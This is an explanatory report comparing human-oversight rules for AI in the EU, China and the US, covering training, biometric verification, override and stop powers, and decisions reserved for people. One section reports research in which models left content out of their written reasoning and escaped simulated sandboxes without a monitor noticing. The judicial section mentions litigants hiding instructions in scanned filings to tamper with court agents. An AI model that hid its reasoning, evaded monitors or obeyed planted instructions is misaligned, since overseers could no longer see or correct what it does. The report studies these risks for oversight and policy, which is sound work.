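The Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace this mandatory duty, as Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reported. Parliament and the Council kept a duty but made it less strict. Since July 2026, providers and deployers have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Parliament and the Council explain in the preamble that a stringent duty did not suit every type of company and put an extra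 burden on smaller ones. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

A company that offers a suitable course has probably met the new Article 4, even if many of its staff learn nothing from it. Under the old wording, a regulator could have asked whether they knew enough. But the sentence that rules out guarantees refers only to the obligation in Article 4. An overseer of a high-risk system must still have the "necessary" training under Article 26, and an employer could hardly prove that she has it just by showing that it offered her a course. Until Article 26's stricter standard applies, however, only the weaker duty in Article 4 is in force.

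### Two people to confirm a match

The Act is most specific about staffing for remote biometric identification. This means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. A wrong match can lead security staff to confront the wrong person. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

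A stadium might use face recognition to keep out banned visitors, assuming that other law allows it. The system matches a man at the gate with a photograph on the list, and one guard compares the images and agrees. If a second guard then signs the first guard's form without looking at the images, only one person has verified the match. The word "separately" requires the second guard to make her own comparison, but the paragraph does not prevent her from knowing her colleague's conclusion. According to the preamble, the two people may come from different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries of the two checks may be a sufficient record.

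The requirement has a large exemption for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Without such a law, a police force would still need two people for every match. A false match in these settings can lead to someone losing their liberty or their claim to asylum, yet each member state can decide that one person, or none, is enough under this paragraph. The rule is therefore most secure for private deployers such as the stadium.

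The Act does not require a second reviewer for a recruiter's ranking tool or a credit score. How many of the first reviewer's missed errors a second reviewer catches depends on how independently the two work.

### China's committee review

China's ethics review measures apply earlier, when someone proposes to research or develop an AI system. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported on 3 April that ten government departments had issued them jointly. Violations can lead to penalties under the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other statutes, even though Xinhua's English report calls the measures a "trial guideline", which sounds voluntary.

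The measures translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* cover AI research, development and similar activities in China that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, public order, or life and health. Universities, research and medical institutions and companies that do such work are responsible for the ethics review and must set up ethics committees that include experts in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law. An organisation without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre, which local authorities or government departments may set up.

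The person in charge of the project applies to the committee with a description of the algorithm, data sources, testing methods and expected uses, and an assessment of the ethical risks with a plan for emergencies. Under the general procedure, at least five committee members must attend the meeting. The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, approve it after changes or reject it, and it can extend that period in complex cases. An applicant who objects to the decision has three working days to appeal. If the risks are no higher than those of daily life, two members can decide under a simplified procedure, but the case returns to the general procedure if they have any doubt or disagree.

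Article 15 lists what reviewers should focus on. On controllability, they ask whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation of models and systems". They also check whether the system can handle extreme situations and whether the applicant has plans for continuous monitoring. Other items cover explainability, logs that make each stage traceable, and the qualifications of the scientific and technical staff.

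The question about users resembles Article 14 of the AI Act, but it is much less specific about people. The measures do not define "users", which for a ranking tool would naturally mean the recruiter but could, on a generous reading, include the applicant. The reviewers do not have to ask whether the recruiter will understand a score or know about automation bias, and the measures do not require her employer to train her. An employer that buys a finished tool and develops nothing may fall outside the measures.

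Some projects need a second round. After the first approval, government departments or local authorities organise a group of outside experts, who have 30 days to give their opinion. The re-examination list has three entries:

- human–machine integration systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve safety or personal health risks.

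An autonomous system that adjusts patients' medication would plausibly be in the third group. A hiring tool, however autonomous, would probably not be on the list, because losing a job is not a safety or health risk in the ordinary sense. The EU classifies the same tool as high-risk. The second round may also not be required where a project must already go through another registration or approval procedure that includes ethical requirements, as some generative AI services must.

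After approval, the project's leader must report changes in ethical risk, and the committee carries out follow-up reviews, generally at least every 12 months, or every six months for projects on the re-examination list. The committee can suspend or terminate a project. These reviews could reveal that users no longer have real control over a system, but they examine the project and its risks rather than the work of individual overseers. If a recruiter approved 400 rankings in an hour, nobody would have to tell the committee unless the project leader regarded it as a change in ethical risk.

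An advantage of this approach is that a committee can demand a better interface while the system is still a plan and easy to change, whereas an EU regulator may first see the product after it has gone on sale. The committee's weakness is that it sits inside the organisation that wants to build the system. The measures require organisations to ensure that the committee can work independently, but its members may still find it hard to reject a project that is very important to their employer. Outside experts reduce that problem only for the listed projects.

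### Minimum practices for US federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), classifies AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency can't avoid that label by adding a reviewer, because a use may be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The agency could still argue that the principal basis was the reviewer's own reading of the file rather than the AI's output.

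Certain uses are presumed to be high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs, diagnosing patients and deciding who receives important benefits. If an agency concludes that such a use does not meet the definition after all, an official has to document this for the agency's chief AI officer. The memorandum then requires seven practices, several of them with a qualification:

| Practice | What the agency must do | Qualification |
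|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world results and prepare plans to reduce risks | Other methods, such as querying the system, if the agency lacks the code, model or data |
| Impact assessment | Document purpose, data quality, effects on rights, costs and dates for reassessment; obtain an independent internal review and a signature accepting the risk | None |
| Ongoing monitoring | Test the system and have people review it periodically for harmful effects and changes | "Where feasible" |
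| Operator training and assessment | Give operators periodic training, specific to the system, in interpreting and acting on its output | The agency sets the interval |
| Oversight, intervention and accountability | Ensure that all three suit a high-impact use, and provide a fail-safe that minimises significant harm | Fail-safe only "when practicable" and consistent with existing agency practices |
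| Remedies and appeals | Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | "Where appropriate" |

The training duty is more concrete than its EU counterpart. The agency must train operators on the specific system and how the agency uses it, so a general course on AI would not be enough. It must also repeat the training and assess the operators. The oversight duty is vaguer than the EU's because it has no list like Article 14(4)'s of what the overseer must understand, and the phrase "suitable for high-impact use cases" leaves the agency to decide what a person should be able to see or change.

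A fail-safe need not depend on a person. Vought gives the example of an automated safety mechanism that must act too quickly to wait for someone's approval if it is to prevent harm. The agency must still work out what oversight and accountability suit such a mechanism. This exception is sensible for something like an emergency shut-off, but it would be harder to justify for a benefits decision, which can usually wait for a person to review it.

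Agencies can be excused from the minimum practices in two ways. Pilot programmes are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, people can opt in or out. Even then, the agency should apply the practices where it can. The chief AI officer may also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The practices do not bind the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system.

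Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had put the practices in place, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. They had some earlier work to build on. The 2025 policy was "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place", according to Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*.

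Agencies must be ready to report to OMB in periodic reviews, in their annual inventories of AI uses or when OMB asks, but the deadline did not require them to publish a compliance report. The public can see a version of most inventories and a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. A citizen could learn from these documents that an agency had waived operator training for a system but, if there was no waiver, not necessarily whether the training was any good. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a rejected applicant for a federal job cannot use it to demand that a trained person operate the screening tool.

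### Understanding what the system did

All three sets of rules depend on a person being able to interpret a system's output. Article 14(4) requires providers to make this possible, M-25-21 requires training in how to do it, and Chinese reviewers look for effective technical means of making systems more explainable. For a credit score built from twenty known factors, this mostly requires good presentation. It is much harder for AI agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks.

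The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies this as "monitorability". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. That is close to what the first and third abilities in Article 14(4) require. For agents, the usual method is a second AI model that checks the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before acting. A human overseer may then see only what the second model flags.

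AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected when the institute warned of the problem in May.

One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. A model that can work out more without writing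 it down can leave more out of its written reasoning. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, without explicit instructions.

In another test, models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a system can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused the task in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up roughly 16% of the total. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the result is a poor guide to how often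 a deployed product would misbehave. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Still, the test shows that an overseer who relies on alarms can miss more with a newer model than with an older one.

OpenAI researchers expect the trend to continue, with models becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Their paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, improves a model's ability to reason without writing. Later training by trial and reward can increase its control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

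These findings matter little for the simple score, but they matter more if an employer replaces its ranking software with an agent that reads 400 applications, searches for further information and writes a paragraph to justify each rank. If the model can do much of its reasoning without writing it down, a paragraph that the recruiter finds clear and persuasive may still leave out what decided the rank. She could not then "correctly interpret" the result, and training would not help, because she would still lack that information.

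The AI Act leaves some doubt about who bears that problem. Article 14(4)(c) takes account of the interpretation tools and methods "available", so a provider could argue that it owes no better explanation than current techniques allow. The duty would then shrink as models became harder to interpret. Article 14(1) contains no such allowance. It requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, whatever tools exist. This second reading fits the purpose of the article better, since oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met. It would mean that some capable agents cannot lawfully go on the EU market for high-risk uses until their providers find another way to show overseers what the agents are doing.

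## Overriding an output and stopping a system

A recruiter who can see that her ranking tool is wrong still needs the power to act on it. Oversight rules describe three different powers of this kind, using verbs such as "intervene", "override", "interrupt" and "suspend", often with several in one clause.

An override rejects one output. For example, the recruiter invites the candidate the software ranked 140th, and the software continues ranking everyone else. In a takeover, a person finishes a task the software has begun. For example, the recruiter turns off automatic invitations halfway down the list and writes the rest herself. A stop function halts the whole system for every vacancy and every recruiter.

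The person handling a case can usually override the output, but must be able to do so before it has an effect that cannot be undone. Taking over from the software requires someone who can do the task and see how far the software has got. In hiring, that person could start the next morning, but a suicidal chatbot user needs someone sooner. Stopping a system affects everyone who relies on it, so an organisation may reserve that power for managers or engineers. They also have to consider what state the system will leave things in when it stops.

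### The EU's override and stop button

Article 14(4)(d) of the EU AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) requires that overseers be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use a high-risk system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter can leave the tool off for a vacancy it handles badly, ignore a score she has seen, or undo a rejection the software has recorded. Reversal is the hardest of these to build because the product has to preserve the earlier state, and she can reverse little if the tool emails each rejection as soon as it calculates the score.

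A provider can't decide in advance when an overseer may disagree, because she must be able to override an output "in any particular situation". Suppose the software lets a recruiter change a rank only after she picks one of five reasons from a menu, and "the software misread the application" isn't among them. She then can't override the output when she most needs to. The provider could reply that it only has to enable her "as appropriate and proportionate". That might justify asking for a reason, but it would hardly justify a menu that blocks the change.

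Article 14(4)(e) covers the other two powers, though it covers stopping the system more clearly than taking over from it. Overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". "Intervene" is broad enough to include a takeover, but because of the word "or", a provider could argue that a stop button is sufficient even if the product offers no way to finish the task manually.

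The article doesn't define a safe state. Suppose the recruiter stops the ranking tool after it has scored 250 of 400 applications. If the employer's other software treats a missing score as zero, the remaining 150 applicants receive rejections because she stopped the tool. A safe halt would mark those applicants as not yet assessed and hold all outgoing letters.

These powers belong to the overseers, whereas the duty in Article 26(5) to suspend use of a system that may present a risk falls on the deployer. Suspension covers only that deployer's own use, so other employers can keep using the same tool until they reach the same conclusion or the provider or a regulator acts. As the article is worded, "without undue delay" applies to the deployer's duty to inform the provider and the authorities, not to its duty to suspend. A court would probably expect suspension to be at least as quick, since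 a warning alone does not protect the people the system is still assessing.

Neither article sets a response time. A single limit would make little sense for both hiring tools and medical devices, and Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the risk and the context. Lawmakers can set response times for particular products, as some vehicle rules do for drivers taking over control. Harmonised standards could do the same for other systems.

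Article 14 also does not require anyone to test the stop control. The general testing that Article 9 requires before a product goes on sale should catch a stop button that doesn't work. After that, no provision specifically requires the deployer to rehearse a stop, although the provider can include a rehearsal in the instructions for use, which the deployer must follow.

The largest omission is that the overseer has no duty to use her powers. Article 14 is satisfied if she could have overridden a wrong score, even if she didn't. Article 26(5) obliges the deployer to act, but only when it has reason to suspect a risk. One bad ranking that an inattentive recruiter let through would rarely give it that reason.

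### The human takeover that China dropped

China came close to requiring providers to use such a power. Its measures on human-like interaction cover services that simulate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published a draft of the measures on 27 December 2025. Article 11 of the draft required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If they found signs of a serious threat to life, health or property, the system had to give prepared replies that calmed the user, encouraged them to seek help and offered professional assistance. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm, a person had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

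Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) called this a "mandatory human operator takeover" and warned that the draft might force fundamental changes to products. The draft did not specify how quickly the operator had to join or what training the operator needed. Providing operators would have been expensive in any case. If one user in 10,000 spoke of suicide on a given day, a service with a million daily users would need operators to take over 100 conversations a day, at any hour.

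The final measures, published on 10 April 2026 and in force since 15 July, contain no such takeover. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's full translation, shows how far the text moved:

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the strongest response | User explicitly speaks of committing suicide or self-harm | User clearly shows an extreme situation that threatens life or health, or faces or has suffered major property loss |
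| Response | A person takes over the conversation; provider contacts guardian or emergency contact | Provider intervenes with necessary measures, such as assistance, and promptly contacts guardian or emergency contact |
| Who must give a contact | Minors and older people | Users in general |
| Safety assessment | Covers human takeovers | Covers "intervention management" |
| Fines under the measures themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm |

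The final Article 13 applies to more situations than the draft's takeover clause did, but it is less strict. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the duty as intervening and promptly contacting the user's guardian or emergency contact, and does not mention a human operator. As the article is worded, a provider could comply by sending the user a model-written message and a hotline number, and automatically texting the guardian or emergency contact. The Chinese law firm Han Kun describes the article as a minimum duty to recognise and respond to risk.

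A regulator could still argue that a person's involvement was "necessary" in a particular case, for instance because the user ignored three automatic messages and went on describing a plan. Article 9 also requires providers to have content-management staff suited to the type and scale of the service, so somebody should be available. But the provider designs its response before any such argument takes place, and it has little reason to include a human takeover that is no longer in the text. The safety assessment has the same weakness. Under the draft, a provider with no takeovers to report would have had to explain why, but "intervention management" can consist entirely of automatic messages.

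The Cyberspace Administration does not appear to have explained why the takeover was removed. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) reported the measures' general aims on the day they took effect, including healthy development of the industry and protection of the public, but gave no reason for the removal. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), an academic critique, compares the draft with the final text on several other points but doesn't give a reason either.

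Cost is a plausible reason the regulator softened its draft. Even under the final text, the companies behind the chatbots Doubao and Qianwen withdrew user-made agents on the day the measures took effect, and Tencent had removed a similar feature from Yuanbao two weeks earlier. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 that the main reasons were high compliance costs and uncertain risks. His comment is only indirect evidence, because it concerns the companies' withdrawals rather than the regulator's decision.

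There are also reasonable arguments against a compulsory takeover. An automatic reply arrives in seconds, while an operator may take minutes to join and longer to read the earlier messages. A user who confided in a machine because it was not a person may stop writing when a stranger appears, and the stranger has to read an intimate conversation to help. But an operator can ask questions, notice that a reply does not fit, and call the emergency services with a clear account of what is happening. A text message to a relative does none of this if the relative is asleep or is the cause of the user's distress.

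The emergency contact list is the part providers have visibly built so far. A reporter for the overseas edition of *People's Daily* (人民日报海外版) tried several companion apps in August 2026 and found that adults had to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. In the same article, education professor Yao Rong warns that pop-ups and a mode for minors do not prove that a platform has done its duty. Yao would also look at whether the platform takes effective measures once it finds a risk.

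In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the researcher Xin Yanyan says that the limits of platform intervention still need defining, because protection has to be balanced against the user's autonomy. 董 and 汪 propose that providers assess users before those users open highly immersive functions, and again if their behaviour changes markedly, with human intervention as one possible response. This would restore human involvement for some users, but it would also mean collecting sensitive information about their mental health.

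*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), which used China's draft for its comparison, found that AI companion laws in New York and California intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm, whereas China regulates the relationship between user and AI much more broadly. The gap in those extreme cases has since narrowed because China's final text dropped the requirement for a person to take over the chat. California's law requires a protocol for referring suicidal users to a crisis service, but does not require a person to join the chat. China's final text also requires the provider to contact someone the user knows.

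### Who can end a companion service

Under Article 19 of the Chinese measures, a user can ask to leave through an on-screen control, a voice command or a keyword, and the provider must then stop the service promptly. The provider may not keep the interaction going to hold the user back. The request ends only that user's session.

The ban on continuing the interaction, which the draft did not spell out, addresses a known design problem. Xin cites foreign research in which chatbots prolonged chats by appealing to guilt when users tried to leave. The word "promptly" still leaves room for one more such appeal. *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), a commentary in the legal newspaper 法治日报, argues that the system should respond at once and that emotional pressure should not be an obstacle to leaving. It is also unclear what counts as a request to leave. Typing "exit" clearly does, but a user who types "I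 should really go to sleep" may just be making conversation, and a provider that earns money from long sessions has a reason to read it that way.

Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk in its service to take measures such as restricting functions or ending the service, and to keep records. The draft covered major safety risks involving a user instead, and allowed the provider to suspend or end service to that person. A company could have complied by cutting off someone in a crisis. The final wording avoids this, but it also drops the draft's duty to report to the authorities, so a provider can restrict a dangerous function without telling the regulator at the time.

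If a provider ends a service, Article 20 requires it to tell users in advance or, where that is impossible, to publish a notice promptly. This is the closest the measures come to describing a safe end state. The article does not require the provider to support users who are attached to their companion. App stores must also refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

Stopping a companion robot has physical consequences. Zhang Li, a law professor interviewed in 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), recommends that designers include a physical emergency stop, which the measures do not require. Cutting power to the motors would be right if a robot is about to hit someone, but a robot that loses power while helping an old man out of a chair may drop him.

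China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends circuit breakers and similar controls for AI in general, so that people can step in under extreme conditions. The framework is not binding and does not set response times, but a company can cite it as good practice when designing a stop function.

### Shutdown duties in US state bills

M-25-21's fail-safe practice binds only federal agencies. The main attempt to impose a shutdown duty on private developers came from California. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and no longer running any copy or derivative under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down their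 customers' models.

The duty would have applied only to copies under the developer's control. A company that had published its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could not have recalled them from other people's computers, so a duty without this limit would have made publishing weights practically impossible. The limit also meant that a shutdown would not have reached the copies over which the developer had least influence.

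The bill also required developers to consider that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. It did not specify what they should do if the model and the shutdown both posed serious dangers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost rather than by whether they operated in risky settings. This objection was not specific to the shutdown duty, but later bills on the largest models left that duty out.

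SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires a developer to be able to shut a model down. But a developer that includes a shutdown procedure in its California framework must follow it, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

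Montana's Right to Compute bill, SB 212 of 2025, mainly limits the government's power to restrict private computing. As introduced, it also had a shutdown clause for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The clause required the deployer to be able both to disable the system's control and to return the infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time.

The enacted law omits that clause. It instead requires the deployer to develop a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. A sensible policy would include a way to regain control, but a deployer could write one that discusses the risk at length without providing a working switch.

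### A power grid that cannot wait for a person

A hypothetical island that needs 2,000 megawatts of electricity shows what such a switch would have to do. An AI controller sends new instructions every four seconds to forty batteries and power stations, and the batteries currently supply 600 megawatts. An operator notices that the controller keeps overloading one transmission line.

She could override a single instruction, but another arrives four seconds later with the same mistake, so she presses stop. The effect depends on how the engineers designed the batteries to behave when they receive no instructions. If they shut down, the island loses 30% of its supply at once. The grid's frequency drops within seconds, and automatic protection cuts off customers to save the rest of the network.

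If the batteries hold their last instruction instead, the line stays overloaded, because that instruction was the faulty one. Demand also keeps changing. If it rises by 10 megawatts a minute in the early evening, the grid is 150 megawatts short after 15 minutes unless other plants make up the difference. The operator could try to set forty devices by hand, but she would take minutes to respond to changes that happen in seconds.

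A better control would transfer the grid to a simpler conventional controller that is already running in parallel with up-to-date measurements. The AI's instructions would stop taking effect at the moment of transfer, and the batteries would move gradually to their new settings. The operator would decide when to switch, and software would handle the steps that are too fast for her. Fixed limits could also automatically block any instruction that would overload a line. The red button can stay as long as it starts this transfer and doesn't simply cut the connection.

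The AI Act classifies systems that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk, so Article 14 could apply to such a controller. The transfer fits the article's wording as a "similar procedure" to a stop button. However, the article requires "the system", meaning the AI system, to come to a halt in a safe state. A provider could argue that it need only ensure its software shuts down without errors or lost data, and that the state of the grid is the utility's responsibility. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 14(2), under which oversight aims to reduce risks to health and safety, because the software could shut down properly and still leave someone on a ventilator at home without power.

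The conventional controller belongs to the utility, however, so the provider would have to identify it as a measure for the deployer to implement, and the utility would have to keep it running and pay for it. If the utility retired the controller to save money and later discovered a serious risk in the AI system, Article 26(5) would require it to suspend the system, even though the suspension could black out the island.

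Montana's abandoned clause was meant to address this problem, but "human control" would not have been enough on its own, since no human can balance a grid by hand every four seconds. The utility needs the second controller, and it needs to practise switching to it when the grid is under little strain. A backup that nobody has used for two years may hold an outdated map of the network, which the operator would otherwise discover only when a line was already overheating.

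## Decisions that only a person may take

An override lets a person correct a machine's result. Some rules go further and reserve the decision for a person, so the machine's output has no effect until that person acts. Article 22 of the GDPR comes close to this for decisions about loans and jobs, but a company may automate them if the applicant explicitly consents. California does not allow software to refuse a patient treatment, even with the patient's consent.

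A rule that reserves a decision for a person has to name the decision, and most also name who may take it, such as a licensed physician or a judge. These rules seldom limit how far that person may rely on the machine's advice, so a doctor who signs whatever the software proposes has still formally taken the decision.

### Denials of medical coverage

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Health insurers may use AI, an algorithm or another software tool to help check whether a treatment is medically necessary, either before it takes place or when the bill arrives, but the tool may not make those decisions. The professional must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical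 history and individual circumstances.

The words "other software tool" prevent an argument about what counts as AI. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses it accepted for that procedure. If the two did not match, a company doctor could reject the claim without opening the patient's file, and could sign off on many claims at once. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that sped up payments, and that patients had already received the care.

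Neither reply would help an insurer under SB 1120, which covers ordinary software and reviews after treatment. A doctor who never opens the file has not considered the patient's history. But the statute sets no minimum review time, and a less extreme case is harder to judge. Suppose the software shows a four-line summary of the file and recommends refusal, and the doctor agrees after reading both for forty seconds. She has considered something about the patient, although the software selected what she saw. A regulator could cite another clause, which prohibits the software from acting to "supplant" the provider's decision-making, but that clause does not specify how much agreement with the software would count as supplanting.

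SB 1120 allows insurers to automate approvals. This is reasonable, since a wrong approval costs the insurer money but does not deprive a patient of treatment, as a wrong refusal can.

Private Medicare Advantage plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled Americans. State law mostly does not apply to these plans, and the federal rule that does is a little weaker than California's. A plan that expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary must first have a physician or other suitable professional, with expertise in the relevant field, review the decision. Software may therefore draft the refusal, whereas in California the professional must decide whether the care is medically necessary.

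In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, explained how this applies to algorithms. Plans may use them to help make decisions, but must base each decision on the individual patient. A prediction of how long someone will need nursing care cannot by itself justify ending that care. CMS proposed further rules on AI in these plans in late 2024, but left them out of the final version in April 2025.

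In the main lawsuit over predicted stays, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict to cut off nursing care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. The tool predicts the length of a patient's stay by comparing the patient with a database of earlier ones. UnitedHealth replies that it helps staff plan care and does not make coverage decisions. But the complaint alleges that managers told employees to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, which is less than five hours either way for a predicted stay of 20 days. If that is true, a person made each decision but had almost no freedom to depart from the prediction.

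The complaint also claims that nH Predict has an error rate of more than 90%, based on how often patients won their appeals. But the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest, so their success rate is not a reliable estimate of the error rate across all refusals.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth, largely because Medicare law displaces state law. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth's insurance documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and a judge can test that promise without deciding what Medicare should have covered. The ruling did not settle whether software had replaced those people. It shows that an insurer can bind itself by contract to have people make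 a decision, even where patients would find it difficult to enforce the regulator's rule.

The government has since brought similar tools into traditional Medicare. In a CMS pilot called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026, private companies use AI to help decide whether certain procedures qualify for payment, but a licensed clinician must make any refusal. The clinician has the qualifications the rule requires but works for a company that earns more when she refuses, because CMS pays the companies a share of the money they save.

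### Online prescriptions in China

Under China's 2022 rules on supervising online medical care, issued by the National Health Commission and the traditional-medicine regulator, AI software may not impersonate a doctor or replace one in providing care, and doctors must verify their identity before seeing patients. The treating doctor must personally issue each prescription, and the rules forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

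China's ban on generating prescriptions with software goes further than SB 1120, which allows software to draft a refusal if a professional makes the determination. Because the Chinese ban covers drafts, a clinic would be taking a serious legal risk if its software filled in the drug and dose for a doctor to confirm, even if she read every line.

But the rules do not stop software from suggesting a diagnosis. If a screen shows "probable bacterial infection; amoxicillin is usual" and the doctor types amoxicillin into an empty form, she has issued the prescription personally. She may have thought no harder than a colleague who pressed "confirm" on a pre-filled form, although typing gives her a moment to notice that the patient is allergic to penicillin.

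Newer Chinese policy makes it harder to tell which medical decisions only a doctor may take. The government's May 2026 Opinions on AI agents, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, promote medical agents that reason about diagnoses and generate customised treatment plans. Most treatment plans include drugs. Unless the health regulator changes the 2022 rule, a developer who wants to follow both documents would have to stop the agent at the plan and leave the prescription to the doctor.

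### Judgments

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued opinions on judicial AI in December 2022. The opinions bar AI from replacing a judge in deciding a case, however far the technology advances. AI results may serve only as a reference, and the person who gives the judgment remains responsible for it. Unlike most rules that reserve decisions for people, the opinions also address reliance on AI. They give users the right to decide whether to accept the system's help and to stop using it at any time.

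That freedom may be smaller in practice. The same opinions support software that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. A judge can ignore the warning, but if her supervisors also see it, she may have to explain her decision, which gives her a reason to follow the pattern. The warnings have a legitimate purpose, since people who commit the same offence should not receive very different sentences because they had different judges.

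The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court has tried to limit what AI may show. In May 2026, the court and three research institutions published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026), a guide to AI agents in judicial work. The court has used large language models since 2023 and now runs several agents together. The guide warns of judges who give an agent only the final instruction, such as "generate the judgment", and skip the fact-finding and legal reasoning. This would in effect create an "automated chain of adjudication".

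To remedy this, it bars anyone from giving an agent the power to judge, approve or decide. The judge must explicitly decide which evidence to accept, what the facts are, which law applies and what the outcome is. The software must block requests for "judgment suggestions" or one-click conclusions, and any workflow with several steps must stop for a person's confirmation at each key decision. Without a recommended outcome to lean on, the judge has to form her own view of the case. The American and EU rules discussed so far let the machine recommend a result and rely on the person not to accept it uncritically.

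The guide cannot remove the machine's influence altogether. An agent that arranges 600 pages of evidence affects which documents the judge reads first, and she may confirm each step as quickly as Cigna's doctors rejected claims. The Shenzhen guide also describes litigants tampering with an agent by hiding instructions in scanned documents or recordings. In principle, it forbids giving an agent raw filings before someone has extracted and structured their contents. Otherwise, a judge could make the final decision herself but rely on a summary that one side had secretly rewritten.

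The guide is a first version, offered as a reference, and it creates no penalties. It may also conflict with the national Opinions from the same month, which promote "full-process" judicial agents that review evidence and generate legal documents. The two are compatible if "review" means tasks like checking for missing signatures, and the judge still decides whether a witness is lying. But a court under pressure to clear its backlog could easily interpret "review" more broadly.

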